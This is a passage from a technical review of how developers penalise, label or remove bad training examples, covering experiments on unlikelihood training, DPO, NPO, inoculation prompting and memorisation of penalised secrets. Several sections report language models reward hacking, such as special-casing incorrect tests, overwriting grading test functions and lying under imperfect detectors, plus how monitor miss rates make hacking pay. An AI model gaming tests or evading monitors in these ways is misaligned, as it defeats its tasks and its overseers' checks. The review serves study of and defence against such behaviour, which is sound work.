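| The same text after the same prompt | Llama-3 8B | Rejected summaries became less likely | Rejected summaries rose on Mistral 7B, by one of two published accounts |
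| The same content in other words | Pythia-2.8B | Paraphrases of rejected responses became less likely | A private fact survived in a paraphrase on Llama 3.2 1B |
| The same text after another prompt | Pythia-2.8B | Shown only in a chart | Held-out passwords rose by 13% per token on Pythia-160M |

None of these experiments tested whether a model with more than 2.8 billion parameters can learn a text purely from penalties and produce it after another prompt. Roger's experiment also doesn't show whether the effect occurs with meaningful text, such as an exploit. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated his experiment on a larger model.

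Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing a larger model. All of Roger's runs together took roughly 30 hours of A100 time. Pythia-12B has 75 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, so if computing time grew in proportion, a 20-minute run would take about 25 processor-hours, spread over several processors to provide enough memory. Such a run should record how unlikely the held-out passwords become after "regular" as well as how far their probability rises after "reverse". If it didn't rise, the measurement after "regular" would help to show whether the model had never memorised the passwords or had learned not to use what it had memorised.

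## Deciding whether to penalise, label or leave out bad examples

It is still unclear whether large models can learn a text purely from penalties, so a developer who finds a bad example has reason to consider alternatives to penalising it. The developer can train on the text with ordinary next-token prediction, adding words or a tag that marks it as bad, or leave it out of training.

### One example, three updates

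Let g be the gradient of the bad text's log-likelihood after its usual prompt, and g_L the gradient when a label is added to that prompt. By the first-order rule, one step of size η changes the text's log-likelihood as follows:

| Treatment | After the usual prompt | After the prompt with the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty, no label | −η × ‖g‖² | −η × ⟨g, g_L⟩ |
| Ordinary training with the label | +η × ⟨g, g_L⟩ | +η × ‖g_L‖² |
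| Removal | 0 | 0 |

Training on a labelled bad example makes its text more likely when the label is present. Without the label, the text becomes more likely if the inner product ⟨g, g_L⟩ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The same inner product, with the opposite sign, determines how far a penalty carries over to the labelled prompt. A large positive value therefore makes a penalty more effective and a label less effective. If penalties on some kind of text generalise well across prompts, a developer has more reason to doubt that a label would contain it.

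The zeros for removal cover only the removed example's own effect. Other examples in the training data can still make the text more or less likely.

### Training on reward tags

Labelling was used earlier in reinforcement learning. A decision transformer is a model trained on sequences of rewards, situations and actions, including poor actions. A developer then asks it for an action that goes with a high reward. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the same idea to text. They put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score from an automatic classifier, and trained the model to predict both tags and text. To generate text, they started from the "good" tag.

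They compared this with removal and with a penalty, using models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. For removal, they dropped the worst-scoring documents and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. The penalty was unlikelihood training on the bad segments. The models had to avoid offensive language, personal data, and violations of a Python style guide.

Tags gave the best trade-off between avoiding bad text and keeping general ability. On offensive language, the average toxicity score of the model's samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. Removing bad text also worked well, and was better than tags at avoiding style violations, but it greatly reduced general ability on personal data and code. Repeating documents may have caused part of that loss.

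The penalty greatly reduced offensive language, and on that task it was by far the most robust method against adversarial prompts. But it only slightly reduced personal data and style violations, and it was the least robust method on personal data. This may be because offensive language relies on a limited set of words that a penalty can suppress everywhere, whereas each phone number is different.

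Korbak and colleagues scored the samples with the same classifiers that had assigned the tags, so the results don't count any bad text the classifiers missed. Adversarial prompts also kept raising every model's scores over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

### How bad-tagged text crosses over

The model uses the same parameters after both tags, so training on bad-tagged text can also change what it writes after the "good" tag. Suppose the logit of a bad token is a + t × b, where a and b are parameters and t is the network's response to the tag, which is +s after "bad" and −s after "good". While the token is still unlikely, the gradient of the token's log-likelihood is about (1, s) after "bad" and (1, −s) after "good", and the inner product of these gradients is about 1 − s².

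If the model responds weakly to the tags (s = 0.5), a training step that raises the token's log-likelihood by 1.25 after "bad" also raises it by 0.75 after "good". At s = 1, training on the bad-tagged text doesn't change the token's log-likelihood after "good", and at s = 2 it makes the token less likely there.

Training on good-tagged text corrects some of the crossover, because raising the probability of other tokens lowers that of the bad one. This correction is proportional to the bad token's probability, so it weakens as the token becomes rare. It also comes mainly from good text in similar contexts, so a fault in bad-tagged text with no good counterpart gets little correction.

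A model can also produce bad text by writing the "bad" tag itself and continuing from there. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that, in the experiments on offensive language and personal data, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tags to zero during generation.

### Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE"

Warnings in ordinary words are harder to block. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with different kinds of material about security flaws. In one version, the insecure code came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the fine-tuned models for code where such flaws could plausibly occur, for example database queries.

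| Material about security flaws | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, unmarked | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about flaws, no code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| None, with extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Training on the marked code made insecure code far more common, and the difference from unmarked code was not statistically significant. But Enkhbayar does not state how many outputs he tested. All six rates for insecure code are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs per condition, although the 12% in the last column doesn't fit that number. With 30 outputs, the counts would be 25 for unmarked code and 23 for marked code, and the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect would run from a 27-point decrease in the rate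 to a 13-point increase. The increase from 5 outputs before training to 23 after it is much too large to be chance, but the increase to 10 after training on prose about flaws could be.

The model trained on marked code reproduced the warning in every output. It had learned to write the warning and the insecure code together, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would write insecure code without the warning. Blocking the warning, as the reward-tag experiments blocked tags, would test this. A programmer reading the output would see the warning, but an automated system might run the code anyway.

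Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model represents describing insecure code and writing it in the same way. He examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. The activation of one feature associated with code execution was 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. This is weak evidence that the model ignores warnings, because a feature that responds to insecure code would be active whenever the model wrote such code, even if other features represented the warning.

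The experiment shows that a warning alone can fail to stop a small model from learning a fault. It covers only code and models of up to 3 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of the warning.

### Where labels and corrections worked

Labels have worked better when the developer put them in the prompt during training and left them out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals.

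Training a model on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. In one experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost completely prevented the broader bad behaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when that instruction was absent. The instruction probably accounted for the malice in the examples but not for the specific coding errors, which the model still had to learn.

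Tan and colleagues suggest that an accurate label makes the bad text less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is consistent with the gradient arithmetic, since training pushes less on tokens that are already likely. If a label raises a token's probability from 1% to 90%, the push on its logit falls about tenfold.

Two controls support this explanation. In one, a placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the fault gave no protection. In the other, the researchers first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked about as well as one that named the language. The effect was weaker in a similar test with an assistant called Alice, who used capitals.

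A label therefore needs to raise the probability that the model gives to the bad text. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts used as labels often fail to elicit the bad behaviour from the original model, possibly because it refuses harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the researchers' earlier wording. If the model hasn't yet learned to produce a particular bad text, a label probably can't make the details likely, however it is worded.

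Labelled bad examples can also affect how a model answers when the label is absent. Tan and colleagues found that their models still gave misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, though very rarely, and gave them more readily under a system prompt that mentioned code security.

Developers can also correct bad examples. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned others into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and tagged the harmful passages that remained. During generation, they steered the model away from continuations likely to lead to the tag. Together, these methods cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The recipe also included filtering, so these figures don't show how much the tags or the corrections contributed.

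### Removing bad answers but keeping their reasoning

Removing bad examples can also fail if the remaining examples still teach the behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. A program could pass the incorrect test only by treating its input as a special case. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

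The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. A second language model judged the answers, and a manual search found two or three hacks that it had missed. The final dataset had only 146 examples.

They then deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they trained it on honest answers but kept the instruction in the prompt, it hacked less often. The increase therefore depended on the change of prompt and not just on the answers.

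Training on honest answers without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds because, as a reader of the post objected, a model trained on hacks with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

The dispute is over what in the training data taught the model the behaviour. Each answer included the model's reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues think this reasoning taught the model to consider passing the tests by any means. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. But in a random sample of ten texts, Azarbal judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

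Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait to other models, mainly those built on the same base, through data that seems unrelated to the trait. To test this, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may have contributed, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

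A reader suggested a third explanation, that the filter had kept mainly problems that were hard to hack, where talking about hacking was the closest the model could come to doing it. Azarbal replied that the model often gave at least one honest answer in ten attempts, even on problems where it usually hacked. Readers proposed training on the answers without the reasoning to help settle the question, and Azarbal agreed that this would be informative. Until someone does this, the reasoning is the most likely source of the tendency to hack, but the evidence is indirect.

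A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), reversed the change of prompt. The researchers had the model write its answers under a neutral or honest instruction, then trained it on them as if the prompt had been more permissive, for example "lie to the user". In tests with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the rewards depended on a lie detector. When the detector caught only 70% of lies, the method led to less deception than standard training.

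With a detector that caught 95%, standard training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4% of answers, and the reversed prompts reduced it to 6.0%. The difference between the two results could be chance. A permissive training prompt therefore seems most useful when the developer can't reliably detect the bad outputs, because an accurate reward works well without it. The method also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

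### Documents that only discuss the behaviour

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports how researchers at Anthropic tested the effect of training documents that describe a bad behaviour without giving an example of it. The researchers generated one set of documents describing a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always hacks rewards when it can, and another describing a world in which it never does. Neither set demonstrated a hack. They then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and tested the models on tasks designed to elicit hacking.

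| Model and measure | Before | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The "always hacks" and "never hacks" documents mentioned reward hacking about equally often but had opposite effects, so the models responded to what the documents claimed and not only to the topic. This is evidence against the idea that any mention of a bad behaviour encourages it. The results were less consistent in other models. The "never hacks" documents didn't reduce hacking in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task, and the "always hacks" documents didn't increase it in the second largest.

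The "never hacks" documents increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this to those saying that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. In the largest model, such reasoning became more common while hacking became rarer. In the programming experiment, by contrast, a model trained on honest answers with test-focused reasoning hacked more. Reasoning about reward evidently doesn't have to lead to hacking, and its effect may depend on what the training data connects it to.

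The researchers call this work preliminary. They used about 92 million tokens of "never hacks" documents and 150 million of "always hacks" documents, all at the end of pretraining, a far higher concentration than in a normal dataset. Later training that resembled a production pipeline removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others.

### Choosing for a secret, a common fault or a rare danger

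For a secret, such as a password or a private address, removal is the best choice. Training on it with a label teaches the model the exact text, and anyone who can add the label to a prompt may be able to retrieve it. Penalising the secret can also teach it to the model, as Roger's password experiment showed, or leave it with an abnormally low probability that reveals it. The developer can often cut out just the secret and keep the rest of the document, but also needs to remove any copies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences to limit memorisation and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all their pretraining data. If a model has already learned the secret, leaving it out of further training won't make the model forget it.

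The case for a penalty is stronger when the fault is common, such as rude replies or insecure code. The model can usually produce the fault already, so the penalty teaches it little new, and the results on malicious replies and offensive language suggest that suppression can carry over to other wordings. Removing every instance is difficult and may also remove useful data. Labels are worth considering if the faulty examples also contain something the model should learn. The label should be in the prompt, where the developer controls it, and the training data should include good examples of the same tasks. Even then, the developer should test for the fault itself, because in the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4.1, a label prevented the broader misbehaviour but the model still wrote insecure code.

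A rare dangerous behaviour, such as exploiting an unknown bug, is the hardest case. Leaving out the exploit's text avoids teaching the model its details, but doesn't stop the model from finding the bug again. If the engineers can fix the bug, they should do that and leave the text out. If they can't, only a penalty, of the three treatments, directly discourages the exploit, and they have to weigh this against the risk that the model memorises it. Documents saying that models don't exploit bugs would avoid giving the details, but there is little evidence that they prevent rare behaviour. After brief further training, Haiku tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.02% of cases without such documents and 0.01% with them. Labelling the exploit is the worst option, because the model would learn how to carry it out and the label would have to keep it from ever using that knowledge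 elsewhere.

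## Setting up a penalty so that it does not backfire

A developer who penalises an output has good reason to expect the penalty to work. In some training runs, penalties alone improved a model about as much as penalties combined with rewards.

### Where penalties worked

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests the penalties and rewards of reinforcement learning separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight answers to each maths problem in its training set, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. One version of the model then trained only against its wrong answers, and another only towards its right ones. The table gives Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, on two sets of test problems.

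| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

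On MATH, penalties alone cut wrong answers from 36.8% of single attempts to 24.3%, almost as much as GRPO did. Training only on right answers did almost as well with one attempt but worse than the untrained model with 256, because it concentrated probability on a few solutions. The gain from penalties on MATH had disappeared by 128 attempts, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as holding for any number of attempts up to 256. The AIME results are less reliable, since the exam has only 30 problems and a score of 53.3% means solving just two more than the untrained model. In the conference version, Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached the same overall conclusion.

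The paper attributes the result to the same softmax mechanism that can strengthen a synonym of a penalised wording. If a model is already good at mathematics, its most likely alternatives to a wrong step often include a correct one, so penalising the wrong step tends to make a correct one more likely. A developer can therefore get some idea of what a penalty will do by sampling the model and reading its other likely answers.

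Training with penalties alone helped at first, but performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps. This decline did not occur when training also included the right answers at a tenth of the weight.

In 2025, another group of researchers compared penalties with removal in a case much like Roger's bug. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where the model could overwrite the test function with its own. Before this training, the model almost never tried this. After 200 steps without countermeasures, about 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written itself. The researchers used a monitor to flag these hacks, and either lowered the reward for flagged answers or left them out of the update.

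When the monitor was always right, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening still rewarded answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and these answers became more common. When the monitor made mistakes, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, at equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points lower for models trained with penalties, probably because GRPO penalises every token of a good answer that the monitor flags by mistake.

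Often a developer can detect some failures but can't confirm success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They trained on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, with about two tests per problem and evaluated with about twelve. A program that failed a test was certainly wrong, but 21% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the training tests were wrong too. The paper's method, NOPO, penalises failing programs and never rewards passing ones.

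With 512 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 67% of CodeContests after NOPO, 51% before training and 49% after GRPO. With one attempt, it solved 27% after NOPO, 25% before training and 37% after GRPO. NOPO is therefore useful to a developer who can sample many answers and pick a good one, but GRPO is better for a user who sees only one.

These results come from training and testing on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. The improvement carried over to three other programming benchmarks, where the model solved an average of 29.5% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% after GRPO.

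### Making the penalty large enough

In the test-overwriting experiment, one penalty run failed because the penalty was too small. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, and an honest wrong answer usually earned 0.5 for its format. A flagged hack also earned 0.5, but the monitor missed 10% of hacks, and these earned the full 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which is more than an honest wrong answer usually earned. As a result, GRPO made hacking more likely on problems the model couldn't solve.

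If a monitor catches a share d of the hacks, hacking pays less than honest failure only when:

d × (reward if caught) + (1 − d) × (reward if missed) < reward for an honest failure

With a 90% monitor, cutting the reward for a caught hack to −0.5 would lower the average reward to −0.1. With a 70% monitor, a caught hack would have to earn less than about −0.8. The researchers proposed a larger penalty but warned that it would also penalize good answers flagged by mistake more heavily. Improving the monitor avoids this trade-off.

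### Dropping pairs that are too alike

DPO doesn't use a numerical reward, so the developer first has to choose which pairs to train on. To stop DPO from making refusals rarer, Razin and colleagues ranked all pairs by length-normalised CHES score and kept only the lowest-scoring ones, whose two responses were the least similar.

Keeping only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. This filter discards at least 85% of the data, so the model isn't trained against faults that appear only in the discarded pairs. The lowest-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. A developer who can't read the hidden embeddings could therefore approximate the filter by keeping pairs whose two answers differ in the behaviour they want to change.

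The alternative is to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term for the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen | x)

Here λ sets the strength of the added term. In the refusal experiment, adding this term also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Like CPO, the term can make the rejected response's probability less likely to fall. Filtering is therefore the better first choice when the main aim is to suppress the rejected response and enough distinct pairs remain afterward.

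Neither remedy is always necessary. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to equally good responses.

### Penalising only the tokens that carry the fault

Deng, Ren and colleagues developed a method called NTHR (negative token hidden reward) to reduce the harm that GRPO does by penalising correct steps in wrong answers. It uses the right answers in a group to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties would do the most damage, and weakens those penalties. In the odd-primes example, it would weaken the penalties on words such as "odd" and "prime". The researchers report consistent gains on maths benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

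GAW-PO and Pivot-SD also spare some tokens from the penalty. All these methods depend on finding the right tokens, because they don't penalize a fault that the selection misses.

A developer using DPO should also consider what happens to the words that the chosen response shares with the rejected one. The table uses the earlier pair, "Madrid hosts parliament" (chosen) and "Seville hosts parliament" (rejected), with the same invented gradients. It shows how one step changes each response's log-likelihood, depending on which words the training acts on.

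| Words the training acts on | Chosen response | Rejected response | "Seville" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All words in both responses | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| All chosen words, only "Seville" in the rejected response | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Only "Madrid" and "Seville" | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Removing the penalty from "hosts" and "parliament" stops the chosen response from losing probability, but the reward on those words in the chosen response then makes the rejected response more likely as a whole. Removing the shared words from both the reward and the penalty avoids this. If the developer cares only about the wrong word, removing just the penalty may still be acceptable, because "Seville" becomes less likely in every case.

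### Weakening the penalty as the output becomes rare

Gradient ascent keeps pushing an output down however unlikely it has become, which can damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the output's probability falls. As Xu and colleagues write it, with Δ for the change in the output's log-likelihood since the frozen reference model, the loss is:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

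The weight on the negative gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to the log-likelihood, which is 2σ(βΔ). With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, the weight falls as follows:

| Change in log-likelihood, Δ | Weight on the penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.54 |
| −30 | 0.09 |
| −50 | 0.01 |

The weight halves only after the output's log-likelihood has fallen by about 11, which makes the output about 60,000 times less likely than before. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner.

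NPO also measures how far an output's probability has fallen relative to the reference model. At the start of training, even an output that was already extremely unlikely gets the full weight. NPO, unlike unlikelihood training, therefore does little to prevent the squeezing effect at that stage. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues proposed Bounded-DPO, which instead limits the rejected response's influence on the loss.

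As a second safeguard, NOPO multiplies the NPO loss on each failing answer by the share of answers in its group that passed the check. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem. If eight pass, each of the eight failures gets a weight of 0.5, for a total of 4. If only one passes, the 15 failures have a total weight of 0.94. If none passes, there is no penalty, because the group contains no evidence that the removed probability would go to a better answer.

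On Qwen3-8B, the average share of problems solved within 16 attempts across five benchmarks was 44.9% before training, 48.3% after GRPO, 49.4% after plain NPO and 52.1% after NOPO. The improvement over plain NPO came from the group weight. But the group weight never penalizes a fault that is present in every answer.

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) instead trains on groups in which every answer is wrong, modifying GRPO to give wrong answers different rewards depending on the model's confidence. It reports better results than GRPO on MATH for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. These separate experiments don't establish whether penalising or skipping such groups is better in general.

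Neither safeguard made long training runs safe. Xu and colleagues warn that prolonged training dominated by penalties can make entropy diverge, meaning that the model's predictions grow ever more spread out. They trained for at most 150 steps and evaluated the last model saved before any divergence. A developer using these methods should also track entropy and keep earlier versions of the model.

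### Penalising what the model currently writes

Penalising the model's own recent outputs reduces the training spent on texts it would hardly ever write. Penalising a token with probability p lowers its logit by η × (1 − p), but the model writes that token in only a fraction p of its attempts, so the average reduction per attempt is η × p × (1 − p). This is 0.24η for a token with probability 60%, but only 0.0001η for one with probability 0.01%. If a fixed dataset contained the rarer token, its logit would fall by almost η each time it was penalised.

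Reinforcement learning automatically trains on the model's current outputs if it samples new answers after each update. In DPO, the developer has to generate new pairs from time to time, which takes more computation and labelling. Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing effect with less computation and labelling by first training the model on both chosen and rejected responses. However, this teaches the model the rejected responses before penalising them, so it is unsuitable when they contain a secret or an exploit.

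Using the model's own outputs isn't enough to prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both responses in every pair, and displacement still occurred. Two samples from one model are often very similar, so a developer who uses them should also filter out pairs that are too alike.

### What these choices do about memorisation

These remedies mainly address displacement, damage to correct text and unstable training. No experiment described here shows that they prevent a model from memorising a penalised text and producing it under another prompt.

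Sampling new outputs may help, because the exact same text seldom recurs. Roger's training data, by contrast, included each penalised password 60 times. But an exploit may be so rare that the model never writes it again, and a developer who keeps training on that one example loses this protection.

Weakening the penalty may also help by reducing the pressure on the model to distinguish the text from similar ones. But Kaleem's results with NPO showed that a weaker penalty can still leave a trace.

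Penalising selected tokens could make memorisation worse. In an exploit, the tokens that carry the fault are often the ones the model can't predict, and training would concentrate on those. Filtering by CHES score helps only if it happens to remove the sensitive example.

If a developer has to penalise an exploit, it makes sense to repeat the exploit in training as few times as possible and to stop penalising it once the model no longer produces it. This precaution follows from how memorisation works, but it still needs testing.

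### Checking the result before and after training

A check should compare the penalised texts with matched texts that the model never trained on. The developer can collect more bad outputs than the penalty needs and sort them into pairs of similar type, length and starting log-likelihood. They then choose one text from each pair at random to penalise and keep the other as its match. General effects of training change both groups, so the effect specific to the penalised texts is:

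specific effect = average change in penalised texts − average change in matched texts

Suppose the log-likelihood of the penalised texts given the original prompt falls from −40 to −70, and that of the matched texts falls from −40 to −54. The specific effect is −30 − (−14) = −16. The fall of 14 in the matched texts may be a benefit, because it suggests the penalty has carried over to similar faults. It could also reflect general damage, which the developer can check for by measuring the log-likelihood of some good, unrelated texts.

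Suppose that, after a prompt asking for weaknesses in the code, the log-probability of the penalised texts rises from −60 to −58 while that of the matched texts falls from −60 to −61. The specific effect is the difference between these changes, +3, which means the penalised texts have become about 20 times as likely relative to their matches. If this holds across enough texts to rule out chance, it is evidence that the model has stored something about the penalised texts.

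For a single exploit, the developer can write 99 decoys that differ from it in their details. If the exploit is no more prone than the decoys to gain probability, it has a 1% chance of gaining the most. Testing ten prompts raises the chance of at least one such false alarm to about 10%, so the developer should repeat any surprising result with new decoys.

The measurements before and after training should cover:

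- The penalised text after its original prompt, both as a whole and token by token.
- Paraphrases of the text, along with new samples that a person or another model judges by meaning.
- The exact text after other prompts, including rewordings of the task, direct requests for the content and prompts from later stages of training.

Sampling alone can miss rare faults. If none of 300 samples contains the fault, its true rate could still be about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. Log-likelihoods can reveal changes in the probability of much rarer texts, but only for wordings the developer thought to test.

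Developers should also repeat the measurements during later training, because a rise can be temporary, as it was for Roger's held-out passwords. As a stress test, they can train a copy of the model to produce some of the penalised texts and see whether the others return more readily than their matches. Deeb and Roger used the same approach for unlearned facts.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
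| --- | --- | --- |
| The text and its paraphrases fall, with no specific rise after other prompts | The penalty worked on everything tested | Repeat the check after later training |
| The text rises after its original prompt | Rewards on similar text outweigh the penalty, or the monitor misses too many cases | Check which tokens rose, then the pairs and the reward for missed cases |
| The text falls, but its paraphrases or the sampled content rise | Probability has moved to other wordings | Penalise new samples with the same meaning and add good alternatives |
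| The text falls after its original prompt but rises after another, compared with its matches | The model may have learned the text from the penalty | Stop repeating the text and test the result on new matches |
| The text appears after another prompt, but was just as likely there before training | This is an ordinary jailbreak | Include that prompt in training |
| The text falls far below its matches after every prompt | The penalty has left a trace that could reveal the text | Use a weaker penalty, or leave the text out and retrain from an earlier version |
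| Good, unrelated texts fall too | Training has damaged the model more generally | Return to an earlier version and use fewer or weaker penalties |

The rest of the training data can also make the penalised text more likely after another prompt. To check this, the developer can train a second copy of the model on the same data without the penalised examples. If the text's probability rises just as much in that copy, the penalty wasn't the cause. This requires a second training run, so it may be worthwhile only for secrets and dangerous exploits.
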